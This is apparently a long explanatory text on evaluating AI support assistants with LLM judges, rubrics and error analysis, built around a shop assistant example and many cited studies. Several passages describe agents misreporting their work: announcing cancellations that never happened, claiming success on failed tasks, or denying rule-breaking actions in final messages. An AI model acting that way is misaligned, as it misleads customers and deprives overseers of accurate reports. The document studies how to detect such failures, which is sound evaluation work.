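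The shop assistant's false reply that order 1042 is cancelled will probably pass on relevance as well as helpfulness, because it addresses the request. Whether it passes on groundedness depends on what the team supplies as retrieved text. If that text includes the tool's error, the judge has the evidence to fail the reply. If the text includes only the shop's help pages, it contains nothing about order 1042. A judge that fails every unsupported claim will then fail this reply along with all the true confirmations, while one that fails only contradicted claims will pass them all.

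*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how far the contradiction rule can mislead. The paper used DeepEval's faithfulness metric, which is a groundedness score. Systems that retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a system that retrieved nothing scored 0.978 because there was no text for its answers to contradict.

A system can also retrieve the wrong text. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system for screening violations of environmental law, points out that a report can still count as faithful when it cites a wrongly retrieved condition. The shop would have this problem if its search found last year's returns policy and the assistant repeated it accurately.

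Comparing the reply with a reference answer that says order 1042 has shipped would reveal the false cancellation. But in another test case, the order is still in the warehouse and the reference answer is "Your order is cancelled." An assistant that writes this sentence without calling the cancellation tool matches the reference exactly, even though the order was not cancelled and will still arrive.

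Groundedness templates are fairly good at checking an answer against its source material. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts rated the faithfulness of 50 answers. Scores from Ragas, an open-source package of metrics for retrieval systems, correlated above 0.77 with each expert's ratings, though the experts' ratings correlated at 0.96 with each other. *ragR* (2026), which brings similar metrics to the R programming language, found agreement with human annotators on 90% to 93% of faithfulness items. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) had criticised the original validation of Ragas for using only two annotators, and both of these later checks also used two.

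The people in those checks rated how faithful answers were to the retrieved text, but a company usually wants to know whether the answer was right. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested how well ready-made metrics from four packages measure this, using a question-answering system at the telecoms company Orange. Two evaluators scored the system's answers to 96 questions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and relevance, and Brabant compared the metrics with the average of their scores. The faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated only weakly with the human scores, as Brabant expected, because those metrics had no access to the reference answers. A metric for harmful content didn't correlate at all. RAGChecker's recall metric, which measures how much of the expected information an answer contains, correlated very strongly.

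Brabant is cautious about the strong correlations because the test included only one system. A metric that measured only how easy each question was would also correlate with the human scores, but it would give every version of the system the same score. The weak correlations are easier to interpret, even though 96 questions leave wide margins of error, because a metric that barely correlates with the evaluators' scores isn't measuring what they scored.

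When average scores are high, there can also be little variation to monitor. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a retrieval system in production, three annotators gave answers an average faithfulness score of 4.78 out of 5, and the LLM judge gave them 4.82. Despite the close averages, the correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' was only 0.59. The correlation was 0.78 for relevance, where the ratings varied more.

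### When the judge has only its own knowledge

A judge with no reference answer or records can use only its model's general knowledge, which doesn't include a particular shop's rules. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 14 days and the assistant says 30. Many shops allow 30 days, so the claim looks correct.

Judges that rate single answers without a reference tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate answers this way, then compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. Llama 70B gave GPT-4's preferred answer a higher mark in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same mark in about 42.5%. The ratings also changed between runs. Even the most stable models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

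References make verdicts more consistent. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding one raised the average agreement among 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. But a judge may not follow its reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and supplied candidate answers to match. The judges should have accepted the candidates that agreed with the reference, but they often relied on their own knowledge instead, and their grading became much less reliable. Common changes to the prompt didn't fix this. A team whose policies differ from common practice should therefore test the judge on those policies, even after writing them into the reference.

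### What the assistant said and what it did

The shop's true and false cancellation messages can have identical wording. Banerjee's Salesforce article, *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, describes the same problem with refunds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database.

A judge that reads only a transcript's final reply can't detect faults that leave that reply unchanged, even if it flags many of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a support desk where a script handled refunds correctly, then inserted one fault at a time. Four of the six fault types, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the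 type, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same conversations just as often.

When told to check each step of the trace, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free conversations. When Mohammadi showed it every step but asked only about the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on faulty conversations than on their fault-free versions, compared with 100 points when it was told to check each step. Most of the gain came from seeing the steps, and the rest from being told to check them. Even the step-checking judge was poor at catching promises that the reply had invented. It caught one of four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases.

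A judge given the full record can still miss a false claim of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents in τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service simulation. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with the agent claiming success. Advani asked five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell these false claims from real successes, using several prompts. The measure was how often a judge rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing would score 50%. No judge scored above 65%, even with the full task specification. Advani attributes this to the judges' reliance on confident closing language. Current models may do better.

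The judge in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) did better at a similar task. It received the agent's tool calls and specific correctness criteria, and generally caught false claims of success. For example, when one agent wrote that it had attached a handbook to an email, the judge detected that the tool call contained no attachment. Checking for an attachment is simpler than working out whether a sequence of bookings and refunds left the database in the right state, which may explain part of the difference.

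The banking agents in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) claimed to have completed an action they hadn't taken in only 0.1% of episodes. But in 26% of the 287 episodes where an agent broke a conduct rule, two judges agreed that its final message denied the action it had taken. Anyone who graded only that message would have recorded a correct refusal.

### A judge that counted warnings as errors

A judge's errors can also create a difference between two systems where none exists. In June 2026, Rodrigues published a preprint claiming that AI agents hallucinate more when they read each other's messages. The new version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), withdraws that claim. The preprint's runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues re-scored the outputs of a later, unpublished version of the experiment, which had shown the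 same effect.

Rodrigues had three agents plan a trip together: a planner, a booking agent and an advisor on weather and dining. Six facts were fixed, including the destination, airport and dates. Rodrigues then planted errors in the agents' instructions and data. Most importantly, Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong city and told it to report that city in every update. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other, called full broadcast, each agent received everything its teammates wrote.

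The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the six facts and one agent's output, and listed every fact that the output contradicted. Under its instructions, any incompatible statement counted as a contradiction. The hallucination rate, the share of facts it flagged, rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with full broadcast. Rodrigues concluded that the booking agent's error was contaminating the other agents' outputs.

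Agents that read each other's messages can dispute them. For example, a planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona. A judge might flag that sentence because it mentions the wrong city, even though the planner is correctly reporting a teammate's mistake.

For the re-scoring, three judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba labelled each fact in 1,832 outputs by whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, asserted the correct value, or didn't address the fact. Rodrigues fixed the analysis plan before the first judge call. The table compares the two main conditions, no messages (25 trials) and full broadcast (10 trials).

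| Measure | No messages | Full broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, any contradiction | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, any wrong value | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges, attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges, asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

When the new judges counted every wrong value, as the original judge had, they reproduced most of the increase. When they counted only values that an agent asserted, the increase disappeared, leaving a difference of −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). The planner and advisor produced 50 of the outputs under full broadcast. By majority label, 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

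The difference in the original type of score is the sum of two other differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{any wrong value}} = \Delta_{\text{asserted}} + \Delta_{\text{attributed}}$$

$$0.1996 = -0.0208 + 0.2204$$

Full broadcast itself caused the extra reports of teammates' errors, because agents can't report errors they haven't seen. The judge's error therefore grew with the treatment under test. More trials would have averaged out random mistakes, but here they would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If agents had reported each other's errors equally often in both conditions, the attributed term would have been zero and the comparison would have been sound, even though both rates were too high. In two other conditions, where agents exchanged summaries at most, the attributed rate rose by less than 0.02.

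The evidence is limited because no human has yet checked the new labels and the prompts asked agents to point out conflicts. Later trials without that request, judged by Claude models, still showed more attributed errors under broadcast. In the trials with the original prompts, the difference in asserted errors was −0.051 when a wrong value counted only if both judges flagged it, but +0.016 when one judge was enough. A contamination effect therefore remains possible, but it would be much smaller than the original 0.265.

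The shop could make the same mistake when it compares two versions of its assistant. Suppose the new version is better at correcting misunderstandings and writes, "The email said your order was cancelled, but it has shipped." A judge that flags every statement that contradicts the order record could flag the reference to the email. The new version would then get a worse hallucination score because it was more open with customers about the shop's mistakes. Rodrigues's four labels would avoid this without requiring more judge calls than the original prompt.

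### The dispute over ready-made metrics

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, are prominent critics of ready-made quality scores. In *Should I use "ready-to-use" evaluation metrics?* (hamel.dev, 2025), they argue that such metrics waste time and create false confidence unless a team uses them for exploration. The current version of their advice, *AI Evals* (hamel.dev), narrows the objection to teams that use the metrics to measure quality. Husain's talk on common pitfalls, *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026), also covers generic metrics, such as helpfulness, coherence and hallucination scores, as the first pitfall it lists.

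The argument against general scores assumes that the failures that matter are particular to each product. hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) gives the example of a real-estate assistant that suggests property viewings when none are available, or confuses one type of client with another. General scores for similarity or verbosity won't catch either mistake. The argument is based mostly on client projects and teaching, and the hamel.dev FAQ warns that it contains sharp opinions about what works in most cases. Results from Brabant and Mohammadi more directly support the claim that general scores create false confidence.

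The claim that templates waste time is harder to assess. A team can attach a template in minutes, whereas hamel.dev estimates that a custom LLM judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. But most of that work is checking the judge against human judgments, and a template needs the same check before anyone can rely on its score as a measure of quality, so using one saves some prompt writing but not the labelling.

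Tool makers are more concerned with how long evaluators take to build. Qiao and Talbot, announcing LangSmith's templates, write that building evaluators for individual steps, whole conversations and tool calls can take weeks, and that teams keep asking the same questions about safety and quality. A template gives these teams a first version to run and correct. Qiao and Talbot base their case on customer demand and give no error rates for the templates. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since one sells a course and the other sells software.

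Qiao and Talbot also argue that a company can keep its quality metrics consistent by attaching one evaluator to many projects. But the same wording may not measure the same thing in each project. A correctness template might pass 95% of replies from the shop's assistant and 85% from an internal legal assistant only because the judge is stricter about legal answers. Comparing one product with itself over time is safer, provided that the judge, its prompt and the mix of conversations stay the same. LangSmith applies an improved prompt to every project at once, which saves work but can shift every score without any change in the products. Even a crude score can reveal a serious failure. If a faulty release makes the shop's assistant send blank replies, almost any quality template should detect it quickly.

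Both sides recommend using general scores to choose traces for people to read. hamel.dev's *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* calls them exploration signals, and Qiao and Talbot list surfacing traces for human review among the uses of their templates. A score helps with this only if it beats random selection. For false claims of success, the best judge in Advani's tests barely did. Of the tenth of conversations it rated most suspicious, 58% were false successes, compared with about 47% of the whole sample, and chance could easily explain the difference. A team that reviews only low-scoring traces could therefore miss its most serious failures, so it should also read some random ones.

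The two sides are closer on customization than their slogans suggest. LangChain describes OpenEvals as a starting point for more specific evaluators, and Braintrust, another tool maker, writes in *What are AI hallucination evaluations?* (2026) that a useful score must match the failures users could see. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what to do first. Qiao and Talbot would let a team run a template, look at the replies that fail and adjust the prompt, while Husain and Shankar would have the team read its own traces before choosing any metric. If the shop started with the helpfulness template and studied only the replies that failed, it would miss the false cancellations, because they are among the replies that pass.

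## Finding and writing criteria for one product

Error analysis means reading traces, noting what went wrong, and grouping and counting the failures before writing any metric. According to hamel.dev, it is the most important activity in evaluation because it shows a team which evaluators to write. The method comes from qualitative social research, where people read interviews and gradually build a list of themes.

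### From traces to failure types

The shop's team could start by drawing 100 traces at random from last month's conversations and choosing someone to judge them. For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends a single domain expert, so that the labels follow one standard and nobody has to settle disagreements. The shop could choose a support supervisor who knows the returns policy and can look up orders while reading.

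For each trace, the supervisor writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong, if anything did, because early mistakes tend to cause later ones. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, it will probably also give the wrong delivery date and address, and correcting the lookup corrects all three. The supervisor describes the problem in the note and looks for its cause later. The notes should also cover problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a reply that says an order has shipped but has no tracking link because the assistant can't fetch one.

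The notes might read "says cancelled, tool returned error", "can't cancel, offers nothing else" and "says 30 days for returns, should be 14". The supervisor sorts them into types and counts each type. A language model can propose the types, but a person has to check them. According to hamel.dev, a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together under "login issues", although the first is a stability problem and the second a speed problem. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the list of types while a person annotates and checks earlier traces for each new type. hamel.dev advises annotating at least 30 traces before accepting such suggestions, because early ones can bias the annotator.

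Suppose the supervisor finds a failure in 38 of the 100 traces. The counts below are invented, and the last column gives the expected results from ready-made templates with their standard inputs.

| First failure in the trace | Traces | Would a ready-made template catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can't do what the customer asked and offers no alternative | 13 | Helpfulness might catch some |
| States the wrong returns policy | 9 | Groundedness should catch the 3 that the assistant made up, but not the 6 it copied from an outdated help page |
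| Announces a cancellation that didn't happen | 7 | Probably not |
| Says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link | 6 | Probably not |
| Asks for information the customer has already given | 3 | Perhaps, if the judge reads the whole conversation |

Templates for toxicity, data leakage and prompt injection would catch none of the 38. Quality templates should catch three and might catch up to 19, but they would probably miss the false cancellations.

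hamel.dev recommends reading at least 100 traces and continuing until new ones stop adding types or changing the existing ones. If the supervisor met the fifth type in trace 58 and no new type after that, this would be a reasonable place to stop. It wouldn't mean the list was complete. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of a failure that affects one conversation in 100. After 42 random traces without a new type, up to about 7% of conversations could still have a first failure that isn't on the list.

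The counts are also rough. Seven false cancellations in 100 traces are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 14%. Recording only the first failure in each trace also undercounts types that tend to occur late in a conversation. The guidance on hamel.dev allows reviewers to tag every independent failure instead, which takes longer but gives less biased counts.

hamel.dev suggests having an agent cluster the traces and choose a diverse set, which should reveal more failure types for the same amount of reading. But if gift-card refunds make up 1% of conversations and 10% of that set, their failures will look ten times as common as they are, so the team should use only randomly chosen traces to estimate how common each type is. A new product has no traces, so its team can write test requests that combine, for example, a type of request, an order status and a customer's mood, then run them through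 the real system. These requests can reveal failure types but not how often customers will meet them.

### Which failures deserve an evaluator

The most common failure isn't always the one to measure first. The advice on hamel.dev is to fix obvious problems, use code to detect failures that a simple rule can catch, and build LLM judges only for failures that persist and take judgment to detect.

The shop's developers can add the tracking link and a line of code that checks for it. Deleting the outdated help page removes the cause of six of the nine policy errors. The 13 dead ends may have happened because nobody told the assistant to offer an alternative. If so, the team can add that instruction, read some new traces, and build a judge if the problem remains. The three repeated questions can wait until the next review.

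False cancellations are the third most common failure but probably do the most harm, because the customer has no reason to write again until the parcel or the charge arrives. They deserve an evaluator right away. Code can read the tool's result, but it probably takes a language model to recognize every way of telling a customer that an order is cancelled. The five failure types therefore call for one LLM judge, or perhaps two.

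Most of the support for this procedure is practitioners' experience. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a small test of one part of the procedure, having people choose the criteria. The test compared two sets of automatic checks on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. Nine checks from a fully automatic system together caught 49% of the bad descriptions, while four checks based on criteria that people had chosen caught 73%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a medical task the two sets did equally well, though the human-guided set had three checks instead of five. The researchers both chose the criteria and labelled the outputs, which favours the human-guided checks.

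### Criteria drift

The same paper is better known for its user study. Shankar and colleagues asked nine practitioners who had built on language models to write checks for a system that extracted names of well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, writes several candidate checks for each, has the user grade outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that best match the grades. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

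Grading outputs changed the participants' criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most entities. Participants also disagreed about what the rule against hashtags meant. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character. Another participant twice reported grading an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

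Teams need to grade outputs to work out the criteria they grade by. A rubric that a team writes in advance and never revises will cover only the failures the team could imagine. But when the team revises the rubric, its earlier labels still follow the old standard. Suppose the shop's supervisor at first passes the reply "I've asked the warehouse to stop your order", then decides it is misleading because several of the orders arrived anyway. The supervisor has to find and relabel earlier traces with similar wording. Otherwise the team will test its judge against two standards at once, and a rise in the failure rate may come from the new definition of failure.

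The study was small and had no comparison group. The participants had answered a Twitter post about validating evaluators, and nearly all of them worked on the same task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, but the sessions were too short to test this. Shankar also co-wrote the advice on hamel.dev, so the study and the advice aren't independent.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten people who had used the services of such experts. Each participant read three requests to a language model, such as one about losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three answers to each request and revised their criteria or added more. Both groups kept adding criteria, often because something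 in the answers was missing or wrong. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable until they had seen the answers, when they wrote an average of 4.2 each.

Many of the later criteria described things the answers already did well, such as using bulleted lists or an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the change was real drift and how much was overfitting, meaning that people fitted their criteria to the particular answers they saw. Their study can't separate the two, because no group revised its criteria without seeing answers. The lay participants emphasized plain language, layout and cost more than the experts did, so a list written by a single expert, such as a supervisor, may leave out things that matter to customers.

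Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs. hamel.dev gives nearly the opposite advice, warning that reviewers with a detailed rubric may focus on its items and overlook everything else. The two recommendations suit different criteria. The shop knows before reading any traces that it accepts returns for 14 days and that a cancellation message must be true. Writing these rules down first makes it harder to relax them later to fit what the assistant usually does, as may have happened with the proper nouns. hamel.dev also makes an exception for known constraints, such as never mentioning competitors. Reading traces is more useful for problems the shop hasn't anticipated, such as the dead ends.

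People can also grade inconsistently even when their priorities haven't changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice from 0 to 10, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, and the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. A research idea is much harder to judge than a cancellation message, but the shop can easily check its own consistency by having the supervisor relabel 30 old traces without seeing the first labels.

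### Pass/fail or a graded scale

hamel.dev recommends pass/fail verdicts for almost everything. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they often choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision. To track gradual progress, a team can split a quality into several pass/fail checks and report, for example, that a reply contained four of five expected facts.

The figures in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seem to support this. The benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Human annotators and three judge models graded reports from three commercial research agents, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between the models and the annotators, measured by macro F1, was about 0.53 to 0.57 with these three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with pass/fail grades.

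F1 measures agreement on one type of verdict. It combines precision (how often people agree when the judge gives that verdict) with recall (how often the judge agrees when people give it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{cases where both gave the verdict}}{\text{people's total} + \text{judge's total}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts:

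| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: satisfied | 36 | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| People: partially | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| People: not satisfied | 5 | 7 | 18 | 30 |
| Judge's total | 49 | 22 | 29 | 100 |

For "satisfied", F1 is 2 × 36 / (50 + 49), or 0.73. It is 0.29 for "partially satisfied" and 0.61 for "not satisfied", so macro F1 is 0.54. If we count every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", people mark 50 failures and the judge marks 51, and they agree on 37. F1 for the combined category is 0.73, the same as for "satisfied", so macro F1 rises from 0.54 to 0.73 even though neither people nor the judge changed their original verdicts.

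Sharma and colleagues obtained their pass/fail figures by merging levels in this way, so the gain of about 20 points shows that much of the disagreement was about whether a criterion was partially met or not met at all, a distinction many teams can do without. It doesn't show that people or judges grade better when asked a yes-or-no question. Chance agreement is also higher with fewer levels. Random guessing among equally common verdicts would give a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three.

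Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a different problem with graded scales: automated judges agreed with one another more than with people. They compared four judges, three of them LLMs, with human raters on seven sets of mostly graded criteria, and found this on every set. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For learners' essays, it averaged 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between judges and people. For an assistant's replies, the averages were 0.66 and 0.31. On six of the seven sets, every judge also gave lower ratings on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this could be because experienced raters share a sense of what earns a 4 that isn't in the rubric. But the human raters didn't agree closely with one another either. Their agreement ranged from 0.29 to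 0.52 on the six sets with several raters.

Other research gives some support to graded scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10. Agreement was high overall but much lower on open-ended tasks, at 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for MT-Bench answers on the 0 to 5 scale. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale and didn't test pass/fail, so their results can't show whether graded or pass/fail scoring is better. They cite earlier work in which human raters of machine-written text were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones.

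A scale can also show progress that pass/fail doesn't, such as when a new version of the assistant writes clumsy explanations instead of incomprehensible ones, but both fail. Whether a scale needs more examples than pass/fail to detect a difference depends on how consistently graders use it. hamel.dev argues that graded scales need larger samples, but merging levels discards information, so a scale that people use consistently can need fewer examples. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, allows partial credit even though each of its criteria tests only one thing.

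Pass/fail can hide uncertainty too. If a criterion is ambiguous, a careful grader may find both verdicts reasonable but still has to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that adding a "maybe" option can preserve this information. According to hamel.dev, difficulty in deciding is a sign that the definition needs work. The shop could let the supervisor mark traces "maybe" and then use those traces to improve the criterion.

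Pass/fail is the natural choice for false cancellations because the team doesn't need to know how false a message was. Tone is a better candidate for a scale, if each level has a description and an example.

### Wording a criterion

The shop's first attempt at a criterion might be: "The assistant handles cancellations accurately, politely and helpfully. Score from 1 to 5." A polite but false reply has no obvious score under this wording, and a low score doesn't tell the developers what to fix. The supervisor's notes support something more precise:

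| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The assistant tells the customer that an order is cancelled only if the cancellation tool has already reported success for that order. |
| Fail | The tool returned an error, and the reply is "All done, you won't be charged for order 1042." |
| Pass | The tool reported success for order 1042, and the next reply is "Order 1042 is cancelled." |
| Not applicable | No reply says or implies that an order is cancelled. For example, the only reply is "I couldn't cancel order 1042 because it has shipped." |
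| Material for the judge | The assistant's replies, and the cancellation tool's calls and results |

The rewritten criterion covers one failure. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, also limits each criterion to one thing, so that a reply can't be both right and wrong under the same criterion. hamel.dev says the most common mistake with LLM judges is asking one to catch too many kinds of error. Politeness and dead ends can have their own criteria if the traces show a need. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) adds that criteria shouldn't overlap, because a reply would then lose points twice for one mistake. Overlap matters if the shop adds the results into a total, but much less if it reports each failure rate separately.

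A team also has to decide whether the judge scores each criterion in a separate call or the whole list in one call. Separate calls guard against the halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression influences the scores for individual qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in LLM judges that scored essays, but it was no stronger than in the more affected of the two human raters on either of the two essay sets. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether the criteria were scored separately or together. Separate calls are therefore a sensible default, but a team with many criteria could compare both methods on its own labelled traces before paying for the extra calls.

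The rewrite also replaces "accurately" with a tool result that came before the message, which the judge can observe. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make judges' scores more stable when the wording of the prompt changed, which is evidence only of reliability.

Examples help mark the boundary between pass and fail. The failing example above never uses the word "cancelled", so it shows the judge that an implied cancellation counts. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points, while having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. Their examples were things a good report might mention, such as a particular study or policy, so the gain from pairing a passing example with a failing one could be different.

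*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* requires criteria to be self-contained, so that the judge needs only the rubric and the reply. That works for instance-specific criteria, but for live conversations the judge also needs some of the trace. hamel.dev advises giving the judge only the parts of the trace it needs, because irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse. A team unsure about part of the trace can remove it and check whether the judge's agreement with human labels changes. For this criterion, the shop could probably leave out the help pages but not the order numbers in the tool calls, because if a customer has two orders, the assistant may have cancelled the wrong one.

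The "not applicable" verdict keeps irrelevant conversations out of the pass rate. Suppose the assistant announces a cancellation in 20 of the 100 conversations, and seven of those announcements are false. If the other 80 conversations count as passes, the pass rate is 93%. If they are marked "not applicable", the pass rate is 65%, because only 13 of the 20 relevant conversations pass.

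## How much a specific rubric improves the judge

A judge should give better verdicts with the rewritten cancellation criterion because it is more specific than "handles cancellations accurately, politely and helpfully". In experiments, the gains from making rubrics more specific or detailed ranged from very large to none. The gain seems to depend mostly on whether the new wording gives the judge information it didn't already have.

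### What a specific criterion changes

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts two criteria for medical advice. A general-purpose rubric might require a reply to "include all relevant clinical facts", while an instance-specific one might require guidance on the dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a user who weighs 50 kg. A judge that doesn't account for body weight will pass a reply that gives the standard adult dose under the general criterion. Like the shop's criteria, the specific criterion supplies knowledge that the judge would otherwise need.

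Specific wording also leaves less room for interpretation, but this helps only if the wording matches what people meant. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

A specific criterion can also fail good answers that its author didn't foresee. The shop's criterion for order 1042 requires the reply to offer a return. Suppose the courier starts letting customers refuse a parcel at the door. A reply that explains this option instead solves the problem with less trouble for the customer, but it fails the criterion. It would probably pass the general criterion "the answer is helpful".

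### Student code

*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compared a general rubric with problem-specific ones while keeping almost everything else the same. The judge graded students' Java programs by combining marks from several language models, mainly by majority vote. The general rubric could be applied to any piece of code and used a scale from 0 to 4. Each specific rubric listed the steps needed to solve one problem and the marks for each step. The prompt included a reference solution with both types of rubric.

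The researchers used 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website and 80 answers to a university exam in object-oriented programming. Two human graders agreed on a mark for each program. The table shows how closely the judge's marks matched the graders' marks. The researchers sorted the marks into five bands before calculating kappa.

| | Algorithm problems | Programming exam |
|---|---|---|
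| Correlation, general rubric | 0.562 | 0.904 |
| Correlation, specific rubric | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Kappa, general rubric | 0.156 | 0.512 |
| Kappa, specific rubric | 0.646 | 0.545 |

The specific rubric greatly improved the grading of the algorithm problems but made almost no difference on the exam. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to how closely students' programs resembled the model solution. The exam gave students starter code and step-by-step instructions, so their programs looked much like the model solution, and the judge could compare the two under either rubric. The algorithm problems could be solved in several quite different ways, so a correct program might not resemble the model solution.

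One of those problems asks whether two words are anagrams. A student can count how often each letter appears in each word, or sort the letters of both words alphabetically and compare the results. The specific rubric lists three such methods, each with its own steps and marks. The judge first identified which method the student had used, and that extra step may account for some of the gain. A program that crossed off each letter of the first word in the second would also be correct, but it matches none of the three methods, so a judge that followed the rubric literally would give it no marks.

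This study couldn't detect that kind of mistake because the human graders used the same specific rubrics as the judge. If a rubric left out a valid method, both would mark down programs that used it, and their agreement would still look good. Sharing the rubrics also gives the specific condition an advantage. The results are good evidence that a judge can follow a detailed marking scheme, but weaker evidence that its marks are closer to what the programs deserved.

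### Strictness

Specific rubrics usually contain many criteria, and the judge can become stricter when it applies them one at a time. On the programming exam, Pathak and colleagues' judge gave marks close to the human graders' when it received the whole rubric in one call, with a correlation of 0.912. With a separate call for each step, the correlation fell to 0.742 and the judge's marks averaged 11.5 points out of 35 below the human graders', even though the prompt told it to be liberal. The researchers suggest that a judge looking at a single step gives no marks unless the code fully satisfies that step.

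*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found similarly strict judges. When human experts marked a criterion as unmet, three LLM judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were more reluctant than the experts to mark criteria as met. The paper suggests that the judges and experts treated partly met criteria differently.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score argumentative essays on five qualities. On four of the five, each judge agreed slightly more with human raters when it scored each quality in a separate call. But the study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the essays, so it would not detect a judge that marked every essay two points too low.

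Separate calls can therefore rank two versions of an assistant well enough and still give a misleading pass rate. If the shop splits its cancellation criterion into several smaller ones, it should check the judge on acceptable replies as well as on failures, because a stricter judge will reject more acceptable replies, which lowers its true negative rate.

### When more detail adds little

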